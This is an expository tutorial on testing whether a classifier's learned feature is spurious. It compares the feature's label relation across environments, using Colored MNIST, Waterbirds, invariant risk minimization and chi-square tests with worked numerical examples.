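# Testing whether a learned feature is spurious by finding environments where its relation to the label changes

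## What is a spurious feature, and why do ordinary test sets miss it?

Most photographs of cows show grass, and most photographs of camels show sand. A classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, can therefore separate the two animals fairly well by the colour of the ground, but it will mislabel a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this case as a thought experiment. A neural network trained on such pictures reaches a low error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and its developers discover the problem only when they try it on pictures from somewhere else.

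The colour of the ground is a spurious feature. It predicts the label in the training data but is not one of the label's causes, so its relation to the label can change. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, propose detecting such a feature by looking for a setting where this relation differs from the one in training. They call that setting a validation environment for the feature.

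A feature, written Z, is a quantity that a model computes from its input and uses to predict the label Y. In the cow problem, Z might be the greenness of the picture or some measure of the animal's outline. An environment e is a setting with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as the photographs from one country. The training data come from environment e0. A feature's label relation in an environment is the conditional distribution P(Y | Z) there, which gives the probability of each label for each value of the feature.

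Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model parameters that give the lowest average error on the training examples. This objective does not depend on what causes the label. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, tested ERM on a synthetic cow problem that used short lists of numbers in place of photographs. In one of their environments, half the animals are cows and the background matches the animal 97% of the time, so P(cow | grass) is 0.97. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds at random across the examples, which lowered P(cow | grass) to 0.5. The error rate of a rule that uses only the background would rise from 3% to 50%. The ERM model had an error rate of 47%, although the numbers describing the animal were enough to classify every example correctly.

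### Why a held-out set does not help

The usual safeguard is a held-out set of examples that the developers put aside at random before training. This catches memorization, because a model that has merely stored its training pictures does badly on new ones, but it doesn't catch reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a model picks the most likely label for each value of Z. Its expected accuracy on fresh examples from e0 is the average of max P(Y | Z) over the values of Z that occur in e0, weighted by their frequency. This number depends only on how Z relates to the label in e0 and how often each value occurs, not on whether Z causes Y, follows from Y or merely accompanies it. The feature with the tighter relation to the label in e0 therefore gets the higher score, and a larger held-out set from the same source only measures that score more precisely.

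Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they controlled for location. At least three rules fit the original images, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no amount of data with the same arrangement can distinguish them.

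The common practice of shuffling data before splitting it makes this problem somewhat worse. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this makes the two sets more alike but discards information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. It also leaves only one environment to test in.

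### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Most experiments on this subject use datasets with a planted spurious feature, so the experimenters know in advance which feature is spurious. Two of these datasets matter most here.

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, starts from the MNIST digits. In the version that Li and Xie use, the construction has three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 1, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 0.
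2. Each label flips with probability 0.25. The result is the final label Y.
3. The colour copies the final label, except that it flips with probability e. Green stands for 1 and red for 0.

Each environment is identified by its value of e, and the standard values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Shape, the true feature, predicts the final label with 75% accuracy in every environment, and no rule that ignores colour can beat that, because the flips are random. Colour is assigned from the label *after* the flips, so it carries information about them that shape cannot. If the two labels are equally common, P(Y = 1 | green) is 1 − e, so the rule "green means 1" is right 90% of the time at e = 0.1, 80% at e = 0.2 and 10% at e = 0.9. On a held-out set from the e = 0.1 environment, colour would be 15 percentage points more accurate than shape.

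ERM relies on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a model with it on environments 0.1 and 0.2, and accuracy was 87.4% in those environments but 17.1% in environment 0.9. With greyscale images, the same training gave 73.5% in the training environments and 73.0% in environment 0.9.

The Waterbirds dataset looks more like real photography. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds are ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

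The 95% is the probability of the background given the bird, but predicting the label from the background depends on the probability of the bird given the background. Since 56 images are 5% of the waterbirds, there must be about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, and about 180 of the landbirds are in front of water. So about 85% of the pictures with a water background show a waterbird. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so the background gives no information about the bird.

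Their ERM model had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average hides the problem because they weighted each combination by its share of the training data, roughly as an ordinary held-out set would. A model that used only the background would get almost every picture in the worst group wrong, so this one had evidently learned something about the birds as well. Learned features can be mixtures, which makes Waterbirds a less clean case than Colored MNIST.

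### Causes and interventions

To say that colour is "not among the causes" of the label, we need to define causes, usually with a structural causal model. This model has one assignment for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and independent random noise. The procedure that generates Colored MNIST is such a model. Shape and a random flip determine the label, the label and another random flip determine the colour, and shape and colour determine the image. The assignment that produces the label is called the label mechanism.

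Arjovsky and colleagues argue that in most image datasets the shape of a digit or a cow *causes* the label, because people make the labels by looking at the pictures. They accept that this does not hold in other cases, such as when the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy.

An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged. Li and Xie, following a standard textbook, distinguish perfect interventions from imperfect ones. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its causes. In Colored MNIST, this could mean colouring every digit green (an atomic intervention, which sets a fixed value) or choosing each digit's colour by a fair coin toss (a stochastic intervention, which sets a fresh random value). An imperfect intervention changes the assignment, but the variable still depends on its causes. Raising e from 0.1 to 0.9 is imperfect because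 the label still influences the colour, but each label now usually produces the colour it rarely produced before.

These interventions change colour's relation to the label by different amounts. Before any of them, at e = 0.1, P(Y = 1 | green) is 0.9. The coin toss and painting everything green both lower it to 0.5, because colour then carries no information about the label. Raising e to 0.9 lowers it to 0.1, a larger change than either perfect intervention produces, while raising e to 0.2 lowers it only to 0.8. Shape's agreement with the label stays at 75% throughout.

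That last fact depends on the label mechanism staying the same. If someone flipped 40% of the labels instead of 25%, the accuracy of shape would drop to 60%, so shape's relation to the label would change too. Aubin and colleagues therefore consider only "valid" interventions, which do not alter the expected label given its direct causes. Without some such restriction, a changed relation would not distinguish true features from spurious ones.

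A feature's relation to the label can also change when the way the feature is generated stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three continuous variables, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, with Gaussian noise at each step. X1 and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which differs between environments. Regressing Y on X1 gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment, but regressing Y on X2 gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 when σ² is 10 and 0.976 when σ² is 20. This difference is small, so detecting it would take a good deal of data.

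### Shortcut learning and its definitions

A spurious feature that a trained model relies on is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut learning" after proposing it in 2020 as a common name for failures that researchers had described separately as dataset bias, anti-causal learning or the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues). Psychologists had seen a similar problem in a maze experiment, where rats appeared to distinguish colours that their eyes should barely register, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

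That is more a description than a formal definition, and there is still no agreed definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a shortcut is a feature that fails when the distribution shifts, one whose correlation with the label is non-causal, or one that small adversarial changes to the input can break. They add their own, which defines a shortcut relative to a second feature and a particular model. It compares pairs of inputs that differ in one of the two features and agree in the other. Roughly, a feature is a shortcut relative to another if differences in it do more than differences in the other to make the model give different answers to inputs that share a label. This definition usefully takes the model into account, but it is very broad. They prove that if a perfectly correct "core" feature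 exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature as one that carries information about the target beyond the core feature during training, but none during deployment. Taken literally, this definition would count colour in Colored MNIST as spurious if the deployment environment were e = 0.5, but not if it were e = 0.9. At e = 0.9, colour still carries information that shape lacks, because red now usually means label 1. A criterion based only on whether the feature's relation to the label has changed covers both cases.

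In practice, researchers use the term even more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12, about 4%, treated spuriousness in causal terms. The most common concern, in 44%, was whether a correlation generalizes to unseen data; 36% considered whether it was relevant to the task. A non-causal correlation can still generalize. The brightness of the night and the height of the tide both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, so statisticians would call their correlation spurious. But the correlation is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. A non-causal feature's relation to the label can change, but only if some environment changes it. Bell and Wang also object that no correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so anyone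 who calls a feature spurious because it fails to generalize must say which environments count. The objection seems right, and restricting environments to valid interventions is one answer to it, at least where the causal model is known.

### Correlation in the data and reliance by the model

A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a model trained on it never uses. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the "shortcut opportunities" in the data from the decision rule the model learns, and newer work on detection keeps this distinction. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first searches the data for attributes A with P(Y | A) different from P(Y), and then checks which of them the model relies on. The method depends heavily on the second step because true features also meet the weak condition in the first. For example, having a hump changes the probability that an animal is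 a camel.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) provides direct evidence of this gap. It planted five spurious correlations in controlled datasets and found shortcut learning in four cases. The strength of the correlation is probably part of the explanation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose true task is the exclusive-or function, in data where a simpler linear feature also correlates with the label. The two features compete during training, and the paper proves that the simpler one inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. The theorem covers one small model, so it doesn't show what happens in large networks with moderate correlations.

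Inspecting the dataset alone therefore cannot show whether a given model has learned a shortcut. Li and Xie start from the trained model instead. Their Z is the feature the model has learned, and in practice they use the model's predicted label in its place, so a change in the relation between Z and the label directly concerns the predictions people would rely on.

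## What is a validation environment for a feature?

Li and Xie call an environment e a validation environment for a feature Z if P(Y | Z), the conditional distribution of the label Y given Z, differs between e and the training environment e0. The name can be confusing, because an ordinary validation set, which developers use to choose settings while they train a model, normally comes from e0 and so isn't a validation environment for any feature.

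Whether an environment qualifies depends on the feature. A collection of digits with reversed colours is a validation environment for colour, but it is not necessarily one for shape.

An environment is not a validation environment for Z if the only change is how often each value of Z occurs. Suppose Z is a model's score, and that 95% of the images with a high score and 60% of those with a middling score have label 1. If the model predicts 1 for both groups, its accuracy will fall in an environment with more middling scores, even if the two percentages stay the same. A drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an environment is a validation environment for Z.

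The comparison makes sense only for values of Z that occur in both environments. If every digit in one environment is painted green, P(Y | red) is undefined there, and we can check for a change only among green images. Li and Xie avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the feature has the same possible values in every environment.

### The causal latent graph

To work out which features have validation environments, Li and Xie use a model of how the data arise, which they call a causal latent graph. Its three variables are a true feature, a spurious feature and the label. The features are "latent" because the classifier doesn't receive them directly. It receives an input X, such as an image, which is a function of both features.

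The true feature is the label's only direct cause, and the spurious feature does not cause the label, even indirectly. Li and Xie also assume there are no hidden variables.

Li and Xie use Reichenbach's common cause principle to explain why the spurious feature predicts the label. Under this principle, if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. Since the spurious feature doesn't cause the label, either the label causes the spurious feature or they have a common cause, which can only be the true feature. These two possibilities match an earlier distinction between fully and partially informative features, from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021).

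In the fully informative case, the true feature contains all the information in the input about the label. In the cow problem, for example, anyone who knows the animal's shape learns nothing more about the label from the ground. Formally, in every environment, Y is independent of X given the true feature.

In the partially informative case, the spurious feature carries some information about the label that the true feature lacks. Colored MNIST is an example because the colour reflects the random label flips. At e = 0.1, a digit from 0 to 4 has label 1 with probability 0.96 if it is green but only 0.25 if it is red.

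Ahuja and colleagues think most datasets with human labels are fully informative, since people label a digit by its shape and ignore its colour. They mention blurred images as a rare exception, because a labeller who can't make out the object may go by the background. They count this as partially informative, but it doesn't fit Li and Xie's graph, because the background is then one of the causes of the label, which the graph rules out.

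In both papers, the label is a yes-or-no function of the true feature, except that random noise flips the label with a fixed probability q below one half. Ahuja and colleagues require the noise to be independent of both features, which gives the fully informative case. Li and Xie require only that the noise be independent of the true feature, so the colour may depend on the flips and their model covers both cases.

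### Why a spurious feature has a validation environment

Li and Xie's Proposition 1 states that validation environments exist for the feature the model learned in training, if that feature is spurious. Their proof takes one line. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The model relies on the spurious feature in e0, so the feature must carry some information about the label there. P(Y | Z) therefore varies with the value of Z.
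2. Now make a perfect intervention on the spurious feature, such as choosing each digit's colour by a coin toss. The colour no longer depends on the shape or the label.
3. No chain of arrows runs from the colour to the label, so the new colours don't affect the labels either. The two are now independent, and P(Y | Z) equals P(Y) for every value of Z.
4. P(Y | Z) varies with Z in e0 and is constant in the new environment. The two must differ for at least one value of Z, so the new environment is a validation environment for the spurious feature.

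The third step would fail for the true feature, because if someone chose each digit's shape at random, the label would still depend on the shape.

The coin toss gives only one possible validation environment. Li and Xie point out that a spurious feature has infinitely many. In Colored MNIST, every value of e other than the one used in training gives another.

The proposition is weaker than it may sound because it relies mostly on an assumption. Li and Xie stipulate that the set of environments contains *all* interventions on the true and spurious features, so the coin-toss environment exists by assumption, whether or not anyone could collect data from it. Arjovsky and colleagues also include hypothetical environments, and give switching off the Sun as an example.

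Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays relies on marks that technicians leave on the images. The proposition implies that randomly placed marks would expose this, but a developer needs actual data, and hospitals may be unwilling to place marks at random. Data from several environments may not be enough either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies a linear version of the problem and warns that a measured difference between environments need not expose every spurious direction (a combination of inputs that a model could wrongly rely on). Data from two hospitals that mark images differently but use the same make of scanner could reveal a model's reliance on the marks, but probably not its reliance on a quirk of the scanner.

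The proposition also starts from the premise that the learned feature is spurious, so it can't help anyone decide whether it is.

### Why the true feature has none

A test also needs the converse, that the true feature has no validation environment. Otherwise, finding one for a feature would not be evidence that the feature is spurious. Li and Xie don't state this as a separate result, but it follows from their equation for the label. Let z be a value of the true feature. If the rule gives 1 for z, the label is 1 unless the noise flips it, so P(Y = 1 | z) is 1 − q. If the rule gives 0, the label is 1 only when the noise flips it, so P(Y = 1 | z) is q. Neither probability depends on the environment, because the rule and q are the same in all environments. An intervention can change how often each value z occurs or what the spurious feature looks like, but not these probabilities.

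An earlier paper, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), starts from the general principle that the distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any variables other than the target.

The word "all" matters because the converse applies to the complete true feature, but not to every part of it. Suppose a model has learned only whether a digit contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do. Of these, only 0 is in the group from 0 to 4. If all digits are equally common, one in four looped digits is a 0, and P(Y = 1 | loop) is 0.375 after the 25% flips. In an environment where zeros are three times as common, half the looped digits are zeros, and P(Y = 1 | loop) is 0.5. This environment is therefore a validation environment for the loop feature, even though loops are part of the shape and the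 labels are generated in the same way.

A feature with no validation environment is not necessarily a cause. For example, a feature that takes the same value for every image causes nothing, but its relation to the label is stable whenever the label's overall frequency is stable. Fokoué (2026) assumes otherwise in the proof of the main theorem in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, claiming that a spurious feature must have an environment where its relation to the label differs because it would otherwise be "invariant and hence causal".

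A feature can have a stable relation to the label even when it is an effect of the label. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model that predicts lung cancer from health records. Infections visible in a chest X-ray are symptoms of the cancer, but the paper classes them as non-spurious because cancer shows up in an X-ray in the same way at every hospital.

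This classification holds only if cancer is equally common at every hospital. Suppose the infection appears in 60% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without. P(cancer | infection) is then 0.75 if half the patients have cancer, but 0.43 if a fifth do. A hospital with less cancer because its patients smoke less could therefore be a validation environment for the infection, even though cancer causes infections there at the same rate as elsewhere.

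### The Colored MNIST numbers

Colored MNIST is simple enough that we can calculate everything exactly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the input to two bits, one for whether the digit is in the group 0–4 or 5–9 and one for whether its colour is red or green.

Suppose the training environment has e = 0.1 and the two labels are equally common, so that P(Y = 1 | green) is 1 − e, as before. Of the digits from 0 to 4 in this environment, 67.5% are green with label 1 and 2.5% are green with label 0. Given both shape and colour, a green digit from this group therefore has label 1 with probability 0.675/0.70, or about 0.96.

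| Probability that Y = 1, given | e = 0.1 (training) | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 (coin toss) | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| red | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| digit 0–4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| digit 5–9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| digit 0–4 and green | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| digit 0–4 and red | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The rows for colour change in every new environment, so each new environment is a validation environment for colour. None is a validation environment for shape. The last two rows, which describe a model that uses shape and colour together, also change, so a model that had learned to read the shape but still used the colour would show the change too.

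As with Waterbirds, the direction of the conditional probability matters. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes the same three environments by the probability of the colour given the label, which is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. These values match the first row only because the labels are balanced. If 20% of the digits were from 0 to 4, 35% of the images would have label 1 after the flips. At e = 0.1, 90% of the images with label 1 would still be green, but P(Y = 1 | green) would be 0.83. Changing the mix of digits therefore creates a validation environment for colour without changing the colouring rule. The rows for shape stay at 0.75 and 0.25.

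### The new environment must leave the label mechanism alone

Even the true feature has validation environments if the label mechanism can change, as the earlier example of flipping 40% of the labels showed. The mechanism can change between real datasets, for example when new annotators follow different guidelines or a second hospital uses a stricter criterion for the same diagnosis.

Ahuja and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, one can imagine an environment whose labels are always the opposite of a given classifier's predictions. No classifier can therefore predict well in every environment unless the environments are restricted in some way. Wald and colleagues restrict them by allowing no arrow from the environment to the label in their causal graph.

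Arjovsky and colleagues' rule for valid interventions is slightly looser than Li and Xie's definition. It requires only that the *average* label given its direct causes stay the same, and it lets the variance of the noise change within limits. This is equivalent to Li and Xie's fixed noise when the label is 0 or 1, because the average is then the probability of a 1, but not when the label is continuous. If a second laboratory measured the same quantity with a less precise instrument, its labels would have the same average but a wider spread. Li and Xie's definition compares whole distributions, so the second laboratory would be a validation environment for the true feature, although Arjovsky and colleagues would accept the change as harmless.

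In some applications, one can check that nobody interfered with the target. Peters and colleagues applied their method to yeast, using 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They knew which gene each strain lacked, so when they looked for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out the strain without that gene. For less certain cases, they suggest assuming that the target was interfered with in at most V environments and requiring the relation to stay the same in all but V of the environments. This doesn't help an analyst who has only one training environment and one new one, because setting aside either leaves nothing to compare.

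**Selecting examples by their labels** causes the same problem, even if every label is correct. Li and Xie's method trains a second model on a matched subsample of the training data, in which each of the first model's predictions is right exactly half the time. Using this subsample as a validation environment would require no new data, but it would mean rejecting any feature that predicts the label.

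Suppose a model classifies Colored MNIST images purely by shape and gets 750 of 1,000 training images right. The matched subsample keeps all 250 errors but only 250 of the correct predictions, so the probability that a prediction is right falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The relation between shape and the label has changed, even though shape is the true feature, because the selection rule discarded 500 correct predictions.

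If the model had instead learned only colour, the subsample would have the same effect as the coin toss. The model would get 900 images right at e = 0.1, and the subsample would keep 100 of those and the 100 errors. Colour would then carry no information about the label, and shape would still predict it with 75% accuracy. So the subsample imitates a perfect intervention on colour if the model relies on colour alone, but we can't tell from the subsample whether it does.

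To exclude such cases, Peters and colleagues let an analyst split a single dataset into environments only by a variable that is neither the label nor one of its effects, such as something that happened before the label arose. The distribution of the label given its direct causes is then the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting data by arbitrary variables can introduce spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation being sought.

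### Earlier methods that use the same comparison

Before Li and Xie applied this comparison to learned features, Peters and colleagues used it to search for causes among measured variables, in a method called invariant causal prediction. Their invariance hypothesis for a set S of candidate variables is that the target's distribution given S is the same in all available environments. They develop it mainly for linear models, where it requires the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment. In its general form, with S as the feature and two environments, the hypothesis is that the new environment is not a validation environment for S.

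In the yeast data, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the strains with deletions than in the normal samples, so the hypothesis failed for the empty set, which uses no predictors. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W. For other pairs of genes, the relation between the two changed in the strains with deletions, so those strains were a validation environment for the predictor.

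Several sets can satisfy the hypothesis, and some may contain variables that are not causes. The method tests every possible set, accepts those it can't reject, and reports only the variables that belong to *all* the accepted sets. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes is accepted with probability at least 95%, and whenever it is accepted, the method reports only true causes. In simulations covering 100 scenarios, the method kept its rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while the rates of the other methods reached 40% or more.

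The method often identifies no causes. In Colored MNIST with the environments e = 0.1 and e = 0.9, it would reject {colour} and {shape, colour}, and accept {shape}. But it would also accept the empty set, because half the images have label 1 in both environments. The intersection of the accepted sets is therefore empty, so the method would not identify shape as a cause. If the second environment also had fewer digits from 0 to 4, the overall frequency of the label would change, and the method would reject the empty set and identify shape. As Peters and colleagues explain, intervening on the effects of a target only rules those variables out. Li and Xie's check has the same limit, since an environment that changes only the colours can provide evidence against colour but no positive evidence that shape is a cause.

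Testing every set of variables is also impractical for images. Ten variables already have 1,024 subsets, and a single pixel is not a sensible candidate for a cause. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to learn the feature itself. IRM looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. With the usual loss functions, this holds exactly when the average label, given the representation, is the same in every training environment. For a 0/1 label, that means no training environment is a validation environment for the representation relative to another. Among the representations that satisfy this, IRM chooses the one with the lowest total error.

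The exact problem is hard to optimize, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the training error that grows as the shared classifier gets further from being optimal in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a model this way on Colored MNIST with e = 0.1 and e = 0.2. Its accuracy was 70.8% in those environments and 66.9% at e = 0.9, where ordinary training reached 17.1%. As Li and Xie note, the condition adds no constraint when there is a single training environment, and IRM reduces to ordinary training.

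IRM can also fail when there are many environments. Ahuja and colleagues show this with a fully informative example in which the label equals a shape bit, and a colour bit agrees with the shape bit most of the time. Suppose a rule adds the shape bit to 0.9 times the colour bit and predicts 1 if the total is at least 0.95. It makes no errors on any combination of the two bits, so its predictions have the same relation to the label in every environment of this kind. But the rule gives colour almost as much weight as shape, so if a new environment had a stronger colour, with a value of 2, the rule would wrongly predict 1 for images with that colour and a shape bit of 0. Testing whether a feature's relation to the label changes can expose this sort of mixture only if the new environment contains feature values that the training data lack.

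Wald and colleagues give the definition closest to Li and Xie's. They say that a representation contains a spurious correlation if the label still depends on the environment once the representation is known. With just two environments, e0 and e, this is the same condition as Definition 2. In their example, a classifier gives certain patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, but 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. Because the same output corresponds to different rates of illness, the classifier may be relying on something unstable.

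A stable relation to the label is also connected to calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated in every environment, its relation to the label is the same in all of them. Conversely, if its relation to the label is stable, its outputs can be adjusted to make it calibrated everywhere without raising its mean squared error. A theorem for linear classifiers in one Gaussian model shows that the weights on spurious features must be zero if the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features, and those environments are varied enough.

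Much of the appeal of Li and Xie's approach is that it avoids requirements like this. Invariant causal prediction, IRM and the calibration method all use several environments to find a good feature. Li and Xie test only whether one feature that a model has already learned is spurious, and a single new environment can show that it is if the feature's relation to the label changes there.

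## How is a shift in the label relation tested?

Samples from two environments will differ a little even if nothing has changed, so a test has to separate a real shift from sampling noise. The null hypothesis is that P(Y | Z) is the same in the new environment e as in the training environment e0 for every value of Z. Rejecting it means concluding that e is a validation environment for Z.

In a neural network, Z is usually a long list of numbers, and no two images give the same list. Li and Xie therefore replace Z with the class that the model predicts. For each predicted class, they compare the true labels of the images in e with those in e0. Because the labels are discrete, they can use a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those expected under the null hypothesis.

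### A worked example

Suppose a model trained on Colored MNIST at e = 0.1 has learned only colour, so it predicts label 1 for every green image. In training, 90% of green images have label 1. A developer now draws 200 green images from environment 0.9. Under the null hypothesis, about 180 of them should have label 1 and 20 should have label 0, but the developer finds 20 and 180. For each label, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count:

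(20 − 180)² / 180 + (180 − 20)² / 20 ≈ 142 + 1,280 = 1,422

With two labels, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the null hypothesis is true, so 3.84 is the threshold for a test at the 5% level. The p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large under the null hypothesis, is effectively zero here.

For a model that had learned shape, the expected counts would be 150 and 50 in both environments. A sample with 144 and 56 would give a statistic of 0.96 and a p-value of about 0.33, so the feature would pass.

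### Known proportions or a second sample

This calculation treats the training proportion of 90% as known exactly, which makes it a one-sample test, or goodness-of-fit test. Li and Xie also call their test a goodness-of-fit test, but they draw 200 examples from each environment. The training proportion is then an estimate with its own sampling error, so a two-sample test is needed. This test compares both sets of counts with their pooled proportions. In the colour example, the pooled proportion is 50%, and the statistic is 256 instead of 1,422.

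The choice makes no difference for a shift this large, but it matters for small ones. If a developer estimates the training proportion from 200 examples and then treats it as exact, the difference between the two samples has twice the variance that the test allows for, so the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test rises to about 17%.

A better option is to run the two-sample test with all the available data from e0. With 10,000 examples from e0 and 200 from e, a fall in the proportion from 80% to 70% gives a two-sample statistic of 12.2, almost the same as the 12.5 from treating 80% as exact.

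The examples from e0 should be ones the model did not train on. Suppose a model classifies digits by their shapes but has also memorized some of the flipped labels, so it is right on 85% of its training images and 75% of new images from any environment. Comparing the 85% with its accuracy on 200 new images gives a statistic of about 15.7, although the label relation hasn't changed.

### Correcting for several classes

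Each class tested adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with two classes and 40% with ten. Li and Xie don't describe a correction. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of classes. With two labels and two predicted classes, a result is then significant only if its p-value is below 0.025, which raises the threshold for the test statistic from 3.84 to 5.02.

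One can also add the statistics from all the classes and compare the total with the chi-square distribution for the combined test. This works better when every class shifts a little. For example, if each of two classes gives a statistic of 5.33, each p-value is 0.021, which the Bonferroni correction raises to 0.042. The total of 10.67 has a p-value of 0.005. But if only one of many classes has shifted, the other statistics mostly add noise, and the Bonferroni correction tends to do better.

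### How large a shift can the test detect?

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a given shift has occurred. In Colored MNIST, P(Y = 1 | green) falls from 0.8 in environment e = 0.2 to 0.7 in environment e = 0.3. For 200 green images from the new environment, the expected counts without a shift are 160 with Y = 1 and 40 with Y = 0, but a typical sample has 140 and 60. The one-sample test then gives a statistic of 12.5 (p = 0.0004). The two-sample test, with 200 green images from each environment, gives 5.33 (p = 0.02).

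Those are the values for a typical sample. Many samples will show a smaller difference, so the two-sample test misses this shift about 36% of the time. The table gives the approximate power for three shifts from 0.8, using one class and a 5% significance level.

| New value of P(Y = 1 given Z) | One-sample power, 200 examples | Two-sample power, 200 from each environment | Examples from each environment for 90% two-sample power |
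|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43% | 22% | 1,464 |
| 0.70 | 92% | 64% | 392 |
| 0.60 | over 99% | 99% | 109 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many examples. If the two-sample test finds no significant change with 200 examples from each environment, that is weak evidence against a shift of five percentage points, because the test would miss a shift of that size more than three quarters of the time. With 50,000 examples from each, the test would usually detect a drop from 0.80 to 0.79, which might not matter in practice. It helps to report a confidence interval for the change as well as the p-value. In the example with 160 and 140 out of 200, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

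The chi-square calculation also becomes unreliable when an expected count is below about five. If a model is right 99% of the time, only two errors are expected among 200 examples, so an exact test is safer.

### False alarms from using predicted classes

Replacing Z with the predicted class changes the hypothesis being tested. The test then treats all images in a predicted class as the same, even if the model's evidence is much stronger for some than for others. If the mix of strong and weak evidence within a class changes between environments, that can look like a change in the label relation.

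The earlier model predicts 1 for images with a middling score (weak evidence), 60% of which have label 1, and for images with a high score (strong evidence), 95% of which do. In training, 20% of the images it predicts as 1 have weak evidence, so the share with label 1 is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.88. In the new environment, 80% have weak evidence, perhaps because the pictures are blurrier, and the share falls to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67.

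P(Y | Z) has not changed, but with 200 examples the one-sample statistic is about 84, so the test strongly rejects. This procedure can therefore have a false-alarm rate near 100% for the original null hypothesis, even though each chi-square test works correctly on the counts it receives.

This averaging can also hide a real shift. If half the images are weak in both environments, and the weak images go from 60% to 80% while the strong ones go from 95% to 75%, the class average stays at 77.5%.

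In Li and Xie's causal model, the false alarm can't happen with a classifier that has learned the labelling rule perfectly, because label noise has the same probability q for every image, so there are no weak or strong images within a class. It also can't happen if the feature has one value per class, such as red or green. Most real classifiers don't meet either condition. Some X-rays are harder to read than others, and a new hospital may have more of the hard ones.

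One remedy is to split each predicted class into groups by the model's confidence and compare each group across environments. In the example, a weak group and a strong group would each show no change. If the model's score is exactly P(Y = 1 | Z) in training, all images with the same score have the same probability of label 1, so changing the mix of images with that score can't cause a false alarm. Real scores only approximate this probability, and narrow score groups contain few examples.

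### Testing without classes

The alternative is to test the original hypothesis with Z as it is. Statisticians call this conditional two-sample testing, which means testing whether two samples have the same distribution of one variable given another. It is equivalent to a test of conditional independence. If E records which environment an example came from, the null hypothesis holds exactly when Y is independent of E given Z, meaning that once the feature is known, the environment gives no further information about the label.

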